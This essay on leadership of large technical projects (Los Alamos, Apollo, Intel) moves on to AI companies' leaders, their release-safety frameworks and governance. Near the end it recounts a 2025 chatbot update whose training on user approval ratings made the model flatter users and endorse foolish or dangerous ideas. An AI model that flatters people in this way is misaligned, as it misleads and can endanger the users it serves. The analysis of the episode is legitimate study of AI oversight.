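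Implosion then had a low chance of success. In a letter to Groves that May, Parsons (1944) had listed as a working assumption that "with good breaks" an implosion bomb might be ready by the end of the year. In August Groves gave the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, a more cautious timetable, with implosion weapons ready in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. He was more confident that a uranium gun bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945.

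Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks. He put Robert Bacher in charge of designing the implosion bomb and Kistiakowsky in charge of its explosives, while Hans Bethe continued to lead the theorists and Parsons concentrated on building and delivering the weapon. He later set up a committee to drive the implosion work forward and brought in an industrial engineer to help the laboratory move from research to production, according to the Department of Energy. The plutonium bomb worked when the laboratory tested it in July 1945.

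Groves chose Oppenheimer, who knew enough physics to decide which scientists to move where, and gave him the authority to move them. Groves himself did not discover the problem and could not have solved it. He had also backed uranium and plutonium at the same time, so he could still fall back on a uranium bomb. A leader can hedge this way without much technical knowledge, but only with an enormous budget. The specialists had not judged the routes very well either. If Oppenheimer had listened only to those who preferred the gun in 1943, the laboratory would have started on implosion much later.

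### Webb and the route to the moon

When John F. Kennedy was choosing a head for NASA in January 1961, his adviser Jerome Wiesner wanted a respected scientist-engineer. Lyndon Johnson, the incoming vice-president, wanted an administrator with political experience. Johnson won, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme. Kennedy chose James Webb, who had directed the federal budget office and served as under secretary of state. Webb kept Hugh Dryden, a physicist, as his deputy and Robert Seamans, an engineer, as general manager.

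In his foreword to Rosholt's *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (1966), Webb described how the three men worked. They made the major decisions together, though Webb had the final say, and one of them carried out each decision. They also jointly questioned the boards that evaluated bids for competitively negotiated contracts of $5 million or more. Contractors did about 90% of NASA's work, so Webb regularly heard specialists defend their reasoning on the most important matters, with two technical colleagues beside him who could notice a weak answer.

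In May 1961 Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade, and NASA had to choose how to get there. In direct ascent, a huge new rocket would send one spacecraft to the moon's surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two or more smaller rockets would carry up parts or fuel, which astronauts would combine near Earth. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the moon while a small lander went down to the surface and came back.

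The third route saved weight because the lander did not have to carry the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home down to the Moon. An engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center calculated in 1960 that this could cut the total weight by half or more. But if the lander failed to meet the main spacecraft, its crew would die about 240,000 miles from help, and nobody had yet carried out a rendezvous in space.

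John Houbolt, another Langley engineer, spent 1961 trying to persuade NASA's committees to consider this route. Hansen (1995) describes their responses in *Enchanted Rendezvous*. One committee dropped the idea after a single member looked into it, a decision its chairman, George Low, later called his own mistake. The six voting members of another ranked it a distant third, and none ranked it first. Houbolt sat on another committee himself, but its chairman would not let him discuss the idea because their instructions covered only rendezvous in Earth orbit. A leader who only counted these verdicts would have thought the experts had settled the question, though most of them had not studied it closely.

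In November Houbolt wrote a nine-page letter to Seamans, several levels above him, asking "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" He feared that the letter might cost him his job. Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo*, admits that his first impulse was to ask the director of Langley to stop Houbolt from bothering him. But Seamans had directed missile projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked on a satellite interceptor at the electronics company RCA, and a rendezvous seemed "quite manageable" to him. If Houbolt had written to Webb instead, Webb would have had no such experience to draw on.

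Seamans did not impose the idea, because he thought nobody could settle such a controversial question by decree. He passed the letter to Brainerd Holmes, the head of manned space flight, whose deputy, Joseph Shea, made NASA's rival centres present their studies to one another. Shea also hired an outside company to check the lander's weight. The company estimated 13,600 kilograms, compared with the 9,000 calculated by the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, which by then favoured Houbolt's route. Shea used the higher figure in his comparisons.

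The main opposition to lunar-orbit rendezvous came from the Marshall Space Flight Center, where Wernher von Braun's engineers built the rockets. They favoured rendezvous in Earth orbit, which would need more rockets. On 7 June 1962, after his staff had argued for that route for six hours, von Braun told them that he supported lunar-orbit rendezvous.

Von Braun was advising against his own centre's interest, but after some bargaining. Apollo Explorer reports that a few weeks earlier, Shea had suggested to him that Marshall could work on a lunar base and a roving vehicle to make up for the work it would lose. Von Braun did give good technical reasons, including that a separate lander would be much simpler to design. He also warned that NASA would miss Kennedy's deadline unless it chose a route within weeks. His change of mind was probably sincere, but it was not based purely on technical grounds.

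Participants still disagreed years later about how much Houbolt had mattered. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston centre, thought NASA would have chosen the same route without Houbolt's "somewhat frantic efforts". Houbolt called the Houston centre's account self-serving "baloney". Low and Seamans both recalled that the idea had little support in 1961, and Low credited Houbolt's letter with reviving it.

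Hansen writes that Webb had preferred direct ascent until his officials persuaded him otherwise. Webb announced the choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous on 11 July 1962. Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, had objected that it was riskier than the alternatives. A panel of outside experts agreed with Wiesner and preferred a direct flight by two astronauts. In September, Wiesner interrupted von Braun's briefing to Kennedy in front of reporters, saying, "No, that's no good." Webb defended von Braun, and the two sides argued until Kennedy stopped them.

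Webb was like a novice hearing experts contradict each other. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. NASA's staff wanted to proceed, and one critic on the panel was a paid consultant to a contractor that disliked the chosen route. Wiesner had found a table that seemed to show a higher chance of disaster with lunar-orbit rendezvous, but Shea said it contained an error. NASA commissioned further studies, which again favoured its choice. On 24 October Webb wrote to Wiesner that he would go ahead with the lander unless Wiesner wanted to take his objections to the president. Kennedy was then occupied with the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner let the matter drop.

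Webb seems to have relied on the people who had studied the question longest and would have to build the spacecraft. Shea estimated that more than 700 scientists and engineers had spent a million hours comparing the routes. That was a sensible reason to trust them, but it would favour insiders in almost any dispute. According to Apollo Explorer, Webb told Wiesner that he valued independent judgement, but that an operating agency could not submit its decisions to it. That attitude could easily lead an agency to ignore a warning it needed to hear, as NASA's managers did before Challenger.

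Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, which showed that lunar-orbit rendezvous could work. It did not show that the other methods would have failed, though Low believed they would have. Wiesner had preferred other methods but had never said that lunar-orbit rendezvous was impossible.

Webb's judgement about money also held up fairly well. In late 1962 Holmes, an engineer, asked for about $440 million more and said it would bring the landing forward by a year. Seamans, Dryden and Webb refused. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* concludes that the extra money would probably have made no difference, because the lander had technical problems that money could not solve and was not ready until the summer of 1969. But Holmes was right that the schedule was slipping, and a better plan came from his successor, George Mueller, who was also an engineer. Mueller calculated in 1963 that the first landing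 might not happen until 1971, and saved time by testing all the parts of the rocket together in a few flights rather than separately in many.

The partnership did not last. Dryden died in 1965. In January 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad. At a Senate hearing the following month, Webb learned from a senator's questions that NASA had carried out a critical review of the company that built the spacecraft. His subordinates had not told him about the review, and his arrangement offered little protection against this because it depended on colleagues telling him what they knew. The foreword to *Aiming at Targets*, Seamans's memoir, mentions the "sad deterioration" of his relationship with Webb around this time. Seamans left in January 1968.

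### Intel's engineers and non-engineers

Intel's first four chief executives all had doctorates in science or engineering. The company made one of its best decisions in 1985, when Japanese competitors were driving it out of memory chips, the product on which it had built its business. Andy Grove, then Intel's president, recalled in *Only the Paranoid Survive* that he asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said a new chief executive would get out of memory chips, and they decided to do it themselves. Both men knew the technology extremely well, but they had to imagine an outsider's view of the company before they could give up a product they were attached to.

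| Chief executive | In office | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Otellini | 2005–2013 | Economics and business; rose through finance and sales |
| Brian Krzanich | 2013–2018 | Chemistry; rose through manufacturing |
| Bob Swan | 2018–2021 | Finance; previously Intel's finance chief |
| Pat Gelsinger | 2021–2024 | Electrical engineering; helped to design Intel's processors |
| Lip-Bu Tan | From 2025 | Physics and nuclear engineering; venture capitalist and former head of a chip-design software company |

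Paul Otellini, Intel's first chief executive without a technical degree, turned down the chance to make the processor for Apple's first iPhone. He told The Atlantic in 2013 that Apple had offered less than Intel's forecast of what the chip would cost to make. The forecast was wrong, and Apple sold about a hundred times as many phones as anyone had expected. Otellini said his instinct had been to say yes, but he had followed the data. In 2006 he also sold the Intel business that made processors for phones and other handheld devices.

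Technical training might have led Otellini to question the cost forecast more closely, but the larger mistake was misjudging how many people would buy the phone, and engineers had no special knowledge of that. Intel also kept a clear lead in chip manufacturing throughout his time in charge.

Intel lost that lead under Krzanich, who had spent his career in manufacturing. The company had planned to sell chips made with its new 10-nanometre process in about 2016, but did not produce them in large numbers until 2019. Krzanich admitted that Intel had tried to increase the density of transistors too much in one step. The plan dated partly from Otellini's time, but Krzanich had been running manufacturing then, so he was unusually well placed to see the danger. He also spent heavily trying to get Intel's chips into phones, and gave up in 2016.

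Swan inherited these problems, and in July 2020 he announced that the next manufacturing process would be late too. He said Intel might pay other companies to make some of its chips. Investors disliked the idea, but Gelsinger later outsourced some important products. Swan seems to have been less perceptive about AI. Reuters reported in 2024 that in 2017 and 2018 Intel had discussed buying 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion, and that Swan decided against it partly because he did not expect generative AI to reach the market soon.

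The board replaced Swan with Gelsinger in February 2021, and many people welcomed the return of an engineer. Gelsinger promised five new manufacturing processes in four years and spent tens of billions of dollars on factories, hoping to make chips for other companies as well. Large customers were slow to sign up. Intel lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, and Gelsinger left that December. Tan, who had both technical and financial experience, took over in March 2025.

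Gelsinger may have had the right plan too late, since a new factory takes years to build and a new process takes even longer to develop. These delays make it hard to credit or blame any of these chief executives for results during their tenure. At most, Intel's history shows that having an engineer as chief executive did not reliably prevent engineering failures, and that the company's engineering could be the best in the industry under a non-engineer.

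### What makes a pair work

Groves and Webb each held authority and relied on a partner for technical judgement. The technical partner needs the power to act on that judgement as well as to give advice. Oppenheimer could reorganise Los Alamos without first explaining neutron physics to Groves, and Seamans could make sure that people who had dismissed Houbolt's idea looked at it again. A chief scientist who can only send memos to the chief executive has much less power.

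Groves and Oppenheimer worked well together partly because each needed the other. Oppenheimer could not have obtained the money, materials and factories, and Groves could not have led the physicists. They also shared a goal and a deadline. At NASA, everyone knew that Webb, Dryden and Seamans would all take part in major decisions, so it was hard to play them off against each other. Webb handled Congress and the White House, which gave his colleagues time to run the programme.

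Pairs can also fail. Otellini and Swan had many senior engineers advising them, and Swan had a chief engineering officer. If the technical partner is wrong or withholds bad news, the partner with authority but no technical expertise may not find out until it is too late. The arrangement works best when the person in charge has another source of information, such as the outside company that Shea hired to check the lander's weight.

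Los Alamos and Apollo were also easier to lead than a company in some ways. The government set the goal and would pay almost anything to reach it. Intel's leaders had to guess what customers would want years later, and they could not afford to try every approach. The head of an AI company who has to divide limited chips between research projects is in a position more like theirs than like Groves's.

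People remember Los Alamos and Apollo because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample for judging paired leadership. Most very large technical projects have both an administrator and a chief scientist or engineer. Suppose pairs lead 90 out of 100 such projects, and 30% succeed whether or not a pair leads them. Someone who studied only the 30 successes would find that pairs led 27 of them, even though pairs made no difference.

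Failed projects with similar leadership are less often held up as examples. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft and never flew one. Military managers ran the project, and some of the country's best engineers worked for them. The Soviet moon program, led by the brilliant engineer Sergei Korolev and then by his successors, chose lunar-orbit rendezvous like Apollo, but its moon rocket failed on all four test flights.

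## Research results at AI companies under different kinds of leader

Meta has come closest to testing whether the head of an AI laboratory needs a research background. In June 2025 Zuckerberg, who remained chief executive, put Wang, who had built a data company, above the people who had been running Meta's AI work. If LeCun was right that Wang did not know how to do research, Meta's models would probably get worse and its researchers would probably leave.

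### Meta's models under Wang

Llama 4 had disappointed people two months before Wang arrived, so he started from a low base. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes "a ground-up overhaul" that began around August 2025. The new laboratory's early models were respectable and cheap. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that in July 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for many kinds of task from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, according to Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

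On 8 September Meta released Muse, an agent that handles personal tasks. It became the most popular free app in Apple's store, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, Witman reported. A month later The Wall Street Journal profiled Wang. The Hebrew version, Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), credits him with bringing Meta back into the AI race but says he caused resentment among staff. In January the press had been quoting LeCun on Wang's inexperience. The profile came out two days before Meta's most capable models, so Wang's reputation seems to have recovered more because of a popular app than because of research.

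Meta released those models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) described Meta as competitive with OpenAI and Anthropic, but criticised its prices and its lack of support for business customers.

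Two weeks later Meta looked much further behind, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and a Google model came next with 50, so Wonder Full presumably scored no more than 50. It had previously led GPT-6 Astra by three points and would now trail it by at least seven.

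One possible reason is that developers train their models to do well on familiar public tests, which helps less when the questions are private. Meta offered some evidence against this. Wonder Full did better on tasks that Meta had not targeted in training than the results of Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. But Meta compared the model only with its own earlier model, not with rivals' models. Meta was not the only developer to lose ground. The gap between the top-scoring model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or will be able to under its developer's plans) grew from 3 points on the old index to 12 on the new one. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

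Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in November and cost $6.95 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Meta did better with small models, where Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

In a little over a year under Wang, Meta went from a disappointing model to competitive ones, but it had not caught up with the leading AI companies.

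### Money, computing power and other people's ideas

Almost anyone in charge of Wang's budget at Meta would probably have improved on Llama 4. Lichtenberg notes that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI, in the deal that brought him in. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in 2026, and it trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that uses about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Meta attributes Wonder Full's better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models, which take more chips to train.

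Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Meta was already one of the richest companies in the world when it made Llama 4, and it employed many excellent researchers. Wang's reorganisation in 2025 is another plausible cause.

Another factor is the people Alexandr Wang worked with at Meta's new laboratory. In July 2025 Meta named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the laboratory's chief scientist. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, also joined. Wang described Friedman's part in Muse to the podcaster David Senra in an interview published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Friedman was probably the first person in the laboratory to use OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular early in 2026, and he told Wang that it had real promise. Wang then spent several weeks of his spare time using it.

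The team had a prototype of Muse within a week or two. It spent the next seven months making the agent reliable, working through a list of more than a hundred things it should be able to do. If this account is accurate, Wang listened to a good adviser, tried the product himself and did not release it too early, none of which takes research experience. However, Wang was in charge of the work, and he gave this account a few weeks after a successful launch.

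Wang also said that more than 200 researchers report directly to him. If he spent a 40-hour week only talking to them, each would get less than 12 minutes, so he can hardly be supervising their experiments. He describes himself as a coach and compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value. LeCun, who says nobody tells a researcher what to do, might at least approve of Wang's hands-off approach.

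Meta's recovery is a weak test of LeCun's main doubt, which was about Wang's feel for research. That feel matters most when nobody yet knows which direction is right. Meta was following a direction others had found, since Wang says that OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed him what agents could become. Wang also wrote in November that the remaining obstacles to automating AI research are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and know-how and experimentation are much of what LeCun said Wang lacked.

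### OpenAI and the companies that researchers lead

A chief executive from outside research has led OpenAI for much longer than Wang has led Meta's laboratory. The table gives scores for models from six companies on the new version of the Intelligence Index.

| Company | Leader | Model | Score | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, researcher | Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 17 November |
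| OpenAI | Sam Altman, start-up investor | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 17 November |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, researcher | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 17 November |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, researcher | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 27 October |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with Wang running AI | Muse Wonder | 44 | 9 November |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, engineer and trader | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 9 November |

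The three November scores at the top come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's first place fits Amodei's prediction in Davos in January that companies led by researchers would succeed. OpenAI's second place fits it less well, since Amodei had named Google as the other such company.

The order of the top two also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 at scientific research tasks and at building interactive 3D scenes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. But when Epoch tested the models on its own staff's work, Fable 5.2 was well ahead.

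OpenAI was ahead of its rivals when it released ChatGPT in 2022 and slightly behind Anthropic four years later. Altman ran it the whole time, apart from a few days in 2023, so his background cannot explain the change. OpenAI's record is good evidence that a company can do leading research under someone who isn't a researcher. But Altman always had eminent researchers beside him, first Sutskever and then Pachocki, so the record doesn't show much about what would happen if nobody near the top knew the science.

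DeepSeek's low score probably has more to do with chips than with Liang. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and V4.1 Flash is also a fairly cheap model to run. Google designs its own chips and can pay for its research with advertising revenue, so a ranking of models partly reflects which companies could afford to train them.

### Companies with eminent founders and little to show

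The table leaves out companies that have never had a leading model. Some of these also have leaders who know the science very well.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by the middle of 2025. It had released no product by the end of that year, as planned. Sutskever said from the start that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. As a result, outsiders can't judge the research of one of the most accomplished scientists in the field. His cofounder Daniel Gross, the first chief executive, left in 2025 and joined Meta.

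Mira Murati trained as a mechanical engineer and was OpenAI's technology chief before she founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Investors put in about $2 billion within months. In its first year the company's main product was Tinker rather than a frontier model of its own. Tinker is a service that lets customers adapt existing models. By the following summer at least two of the company's founders, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, had left.

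Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, so few people have a stronger claim to technical expertise. He left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped build, and founded Character.AI, as AGI-Signal recounts in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Google later paid about $2.7 billion to get him back. The deal was good for Character.AI's investors, but the company never rivaled Google or OpenAI in building frontier models.

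These companies are young and small compared with Google, and a new company led by a generalist might have done no better. Still, someone who looks only at Anthropic and Google DeepMind will overestimate how often companies run by eminent researchers produce leading models.

### Whom researchers choose to work for

The most specific claim in the argument for expert leaders is about hiring. If Goodall and LeCun are right, a leader like Wang should find it harder to attract and keep researchers. LeCun predicted in January that more of Meta's staff would leave.

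Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, left the company in September 2026. Tulloch had worked in the part of the laboratory that Wang ran and had put off leaving until Muse came out. Albergotti could not establish why he left. Departures from Meta are hard to interpret because the company also cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams in October 2025, and those layoffs are not evidence of what researchers think of Wang.

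Besides Dawn Song, Meta recruited the computer scientists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois in July 2026. Metz followed in August and reports to Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 to join Murati, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and moved to Meta a few months later. Both times he could have stayed with or returned to a leader with a strong technical background, but he chose to work under Altman and then Wang.

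Google DeepMind had a worse summer than Meta, even though Hassabis is a Nobel laureate. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic in the same week of June. Jumper's departure suggests that having a scientist at the top is not enough to keep other scientists, even one who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for their work on predicting the shapes of proteins.

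Jumper moved from one company led by a researcher to another, so his choice isn't evidence for either kind of leader. Shazeer's move is weak evidence for leaders who aren't researchers, because he left Hassabis for Altman. Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's first day.

Figures on staff movements are scarce and must be read carefully. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind were going to Anthropic. That is a share of departures, so it doesn't show what proportion of its researchers DeepMind lost. If 40 of 2,000 researchers left and 10 of them joined Anthropic, the share would be a quarter, but DeepMind would have lost only 2% of its researchers. The figure is better evidence that Anthropic attracts researchers than that DeepMind can't keep them.

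In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's staff and 78% of DeepMind's were still there two years after they joined, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. This is the best evidence from AI companies for Goodall's prediction, since the two companies with researchers in charge both kept more of their staff than the other two. But with only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in six. The estimate also dates from before Wang joined Meta, when LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, so Wang did not cause Meta's low figure.

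Researchers also move for reasons that have little to do with who leads a company. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, by 张, describes professors leaving American universities for AI companies mainly because the companies have the chips their research needs. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to go back to a university after using those chips. Pay and shares matter too. OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public before Shazeer joined it, and Anthropic filed publicly four months after it hired Jumper. A researcher who joined either company in June could hope to make a fortune quite soon.

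Meta's recruits may therefore have come for its chips and money despite Wang, or because they liked the freedom he offers. Either way, his lack of research experience did not stop them from joining, though it may have deterred others whose decisions were not reported.

### Why six companies cannot settle the question

A simple calculation shows how little the ranking in the table can prove. Researchers lead three of the six companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Moonshot, which come first, third and fourth. Adding up those places gives

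1 + 3 + 4 = 8

If a leader's background made no difference, the three companies led by researchers would be equally likely to take any three of the six places. Four of the 20 possible combinations add up to 8 or less (1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 4; 1, 2, 5; and 1, 3, 4), so these companies would do at least this well by chance one time in five. Even the best possible result, taking the top three places, would happen by chance one time in 20.

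The result also depends on how one classifies Liang. His work in algorithmic trading is closer to machine learning than anything Altman did. If he counts as a researcher, the four companies led by researchers have an average place of

(1 + 3 + 4 + 6) ÷ 4 = 3.5

and OpenAI and Meta, in second and fifth place, also have an average of 3.5. The advantage disappears completely because one man has moved from one group to the other.

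Comparing more companies would help, but they would still differ in more than their leaders' backgrounds. Anthropic and DeepSeek, for example, also differ in their country, chips, customers and age. Nor can the companies' results be treated as independent, because the companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and all build on Google's transformer. Some of the people who deserve credit for OpenAI's models trained under Hassabis, and some who deserve credit for Meta's trained under Altman.

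A company can build one of the two or three best models in the world under a chief executive who has never been a researcher, as OpenAI has done repeatedly. Some good researchers will work for a leader who has never done research, and having a famous scientist in charge does not stop other famous scientists from leaving. Amodei's claim may still be true in a weaker form, that a research background improves a company's chances, but the evidence is compatible with a fairly large advantage or with none.

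No company has built a frontier model without an experienced researcher in charge of the research. Sutskever and then Pachocki led research under Altman, and Zhao led it under Wang. No company seems to have tried to do without such a researcher, so there is no evidence of how one would perform.

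## Who makes safety decisions at AI companies, and how they have gone

Pachocki can decide how OpenAI trains a model, but running the research does not give him the final say on releasing it. Most of the leading companies have published safety frameworks that set out who makes that decision. These frameworks show where a chief executive has to use their own judgement. A few decisions from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to ask whether a more technical leader would have decided differently.

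### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. It concerns only severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated High in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development.

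Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test the model and report on what it can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

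The chief executive influences the process well before that last step. They appoint the advisory group's members and chair, decide what resources the safeguards get, and accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group. The need to act quickly in an emergency is a reason to let the chief executive stop a release without waiting for the group's advice, but a much weaker reason to let them approve one against that advice.

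A chief executive who relies on advisers also needs them to stay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several people who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team and said that the research leaders for each dangerous ability all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

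In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November it described a longer process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (summarised in Japanese in 日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). A model starts in a sealed-off research environment, then goes to OpenAI's own staff, who may let it work with the company's messages and source code, and then to the public. It has to pass a safety review before each move. The advisory group may examine the decision at any stage, and the board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before public release.

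OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Thiokol's managers reversed that burden before the Challenger launch.

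According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior people, such as a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The reviewers named do not include the chief executive, Sam Altman. If OpenAI follows these guidelines, its technical leaders will be able to stop a training run without persuading Altman, though he will still have a large say in choosing them.

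### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic put five versions of its safety framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the October 2024 version, staff tested a model and wrote a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer that same month, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He and the chief executive both had research backgrounds.

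The 2026 versions give outsiders a larger role. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its released models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, and the trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, according to Anthropic (2026).

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the trust and the board must also approve a decision to go ahead when it rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If a rival has already released a model that gives useful help with a cyberattack, releasing a second one may add little danger, even if both are more dangerous than anybody would like. A company under pressure from rivals will find this argument convenient, so it makes sense to have somebody else approve it.

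Anthropic's leaders still have a great deal of discretion. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore the commitments to pause that it weakened in version 3.0, and to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones. Anthropic has said that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which leaves the decision to its leaders. Numerical thresholds may also be hard to set. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that such judgements were becoming "more subjective than we would like". Technical knowledge should help a leader most when the tests no longer give clear results and specialists have to interpret them.

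Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, staff had to prepare a safety case when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, and one of the company's internal governance bodies had to find the remaining risk acceptable before release. Shane Legg, a researcher who cofounded DeepMind with Hassabis, led a council that advised on the most serious risks. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who trained as a materials engineer, rose through product management and never did AI research.

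Meta's February 2025 framework was vaguer. Research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields if needed, and "a leadership team" then approved the model or asked for more work. Meta did not list the team's members. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so nobody at Meta can overrule him if he insists on a release.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

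On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, even when their ideas were foolish or dangerous. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published a fairly frank account of the decision the following week.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other people's, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each model by hand, felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later said this was the wrong call.

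The two favourable results were less independent than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal to this update based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being flattered, so the signal rewarded flattery. The trial then measured, in effect, whether people liked the result, so a leader who treated it as a separate check would have been counting the same evidence twice.

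Knowledge of safety research could well have helped here. By 2023 researchers had shown that models trained on human approval tend to tell people what they want to hear, so a leader who knew this had good reason to ask whether anyone had tested for it. Experience in programming or building data centres would not have given a leader that reason. However, OpenAI already employed people who knew about the problem, and under its published guidelines models were not supposed to flatter users. OpenAI did not say in its account who made the decision, so Altman's part in it is unclear.

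Even a leader without this knowledge could have delayed the update for a week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a worry they could not quantify, and in both cases the decision favoured the people who had numbers. OpenAI then changed its procedure, promising to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the evidence is an impression and the measurements look good. The Preparedness Framework would not have caught the update, because flattery is not one of the three dangerous abilities it covers.

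### Holding back Mythos and Astra

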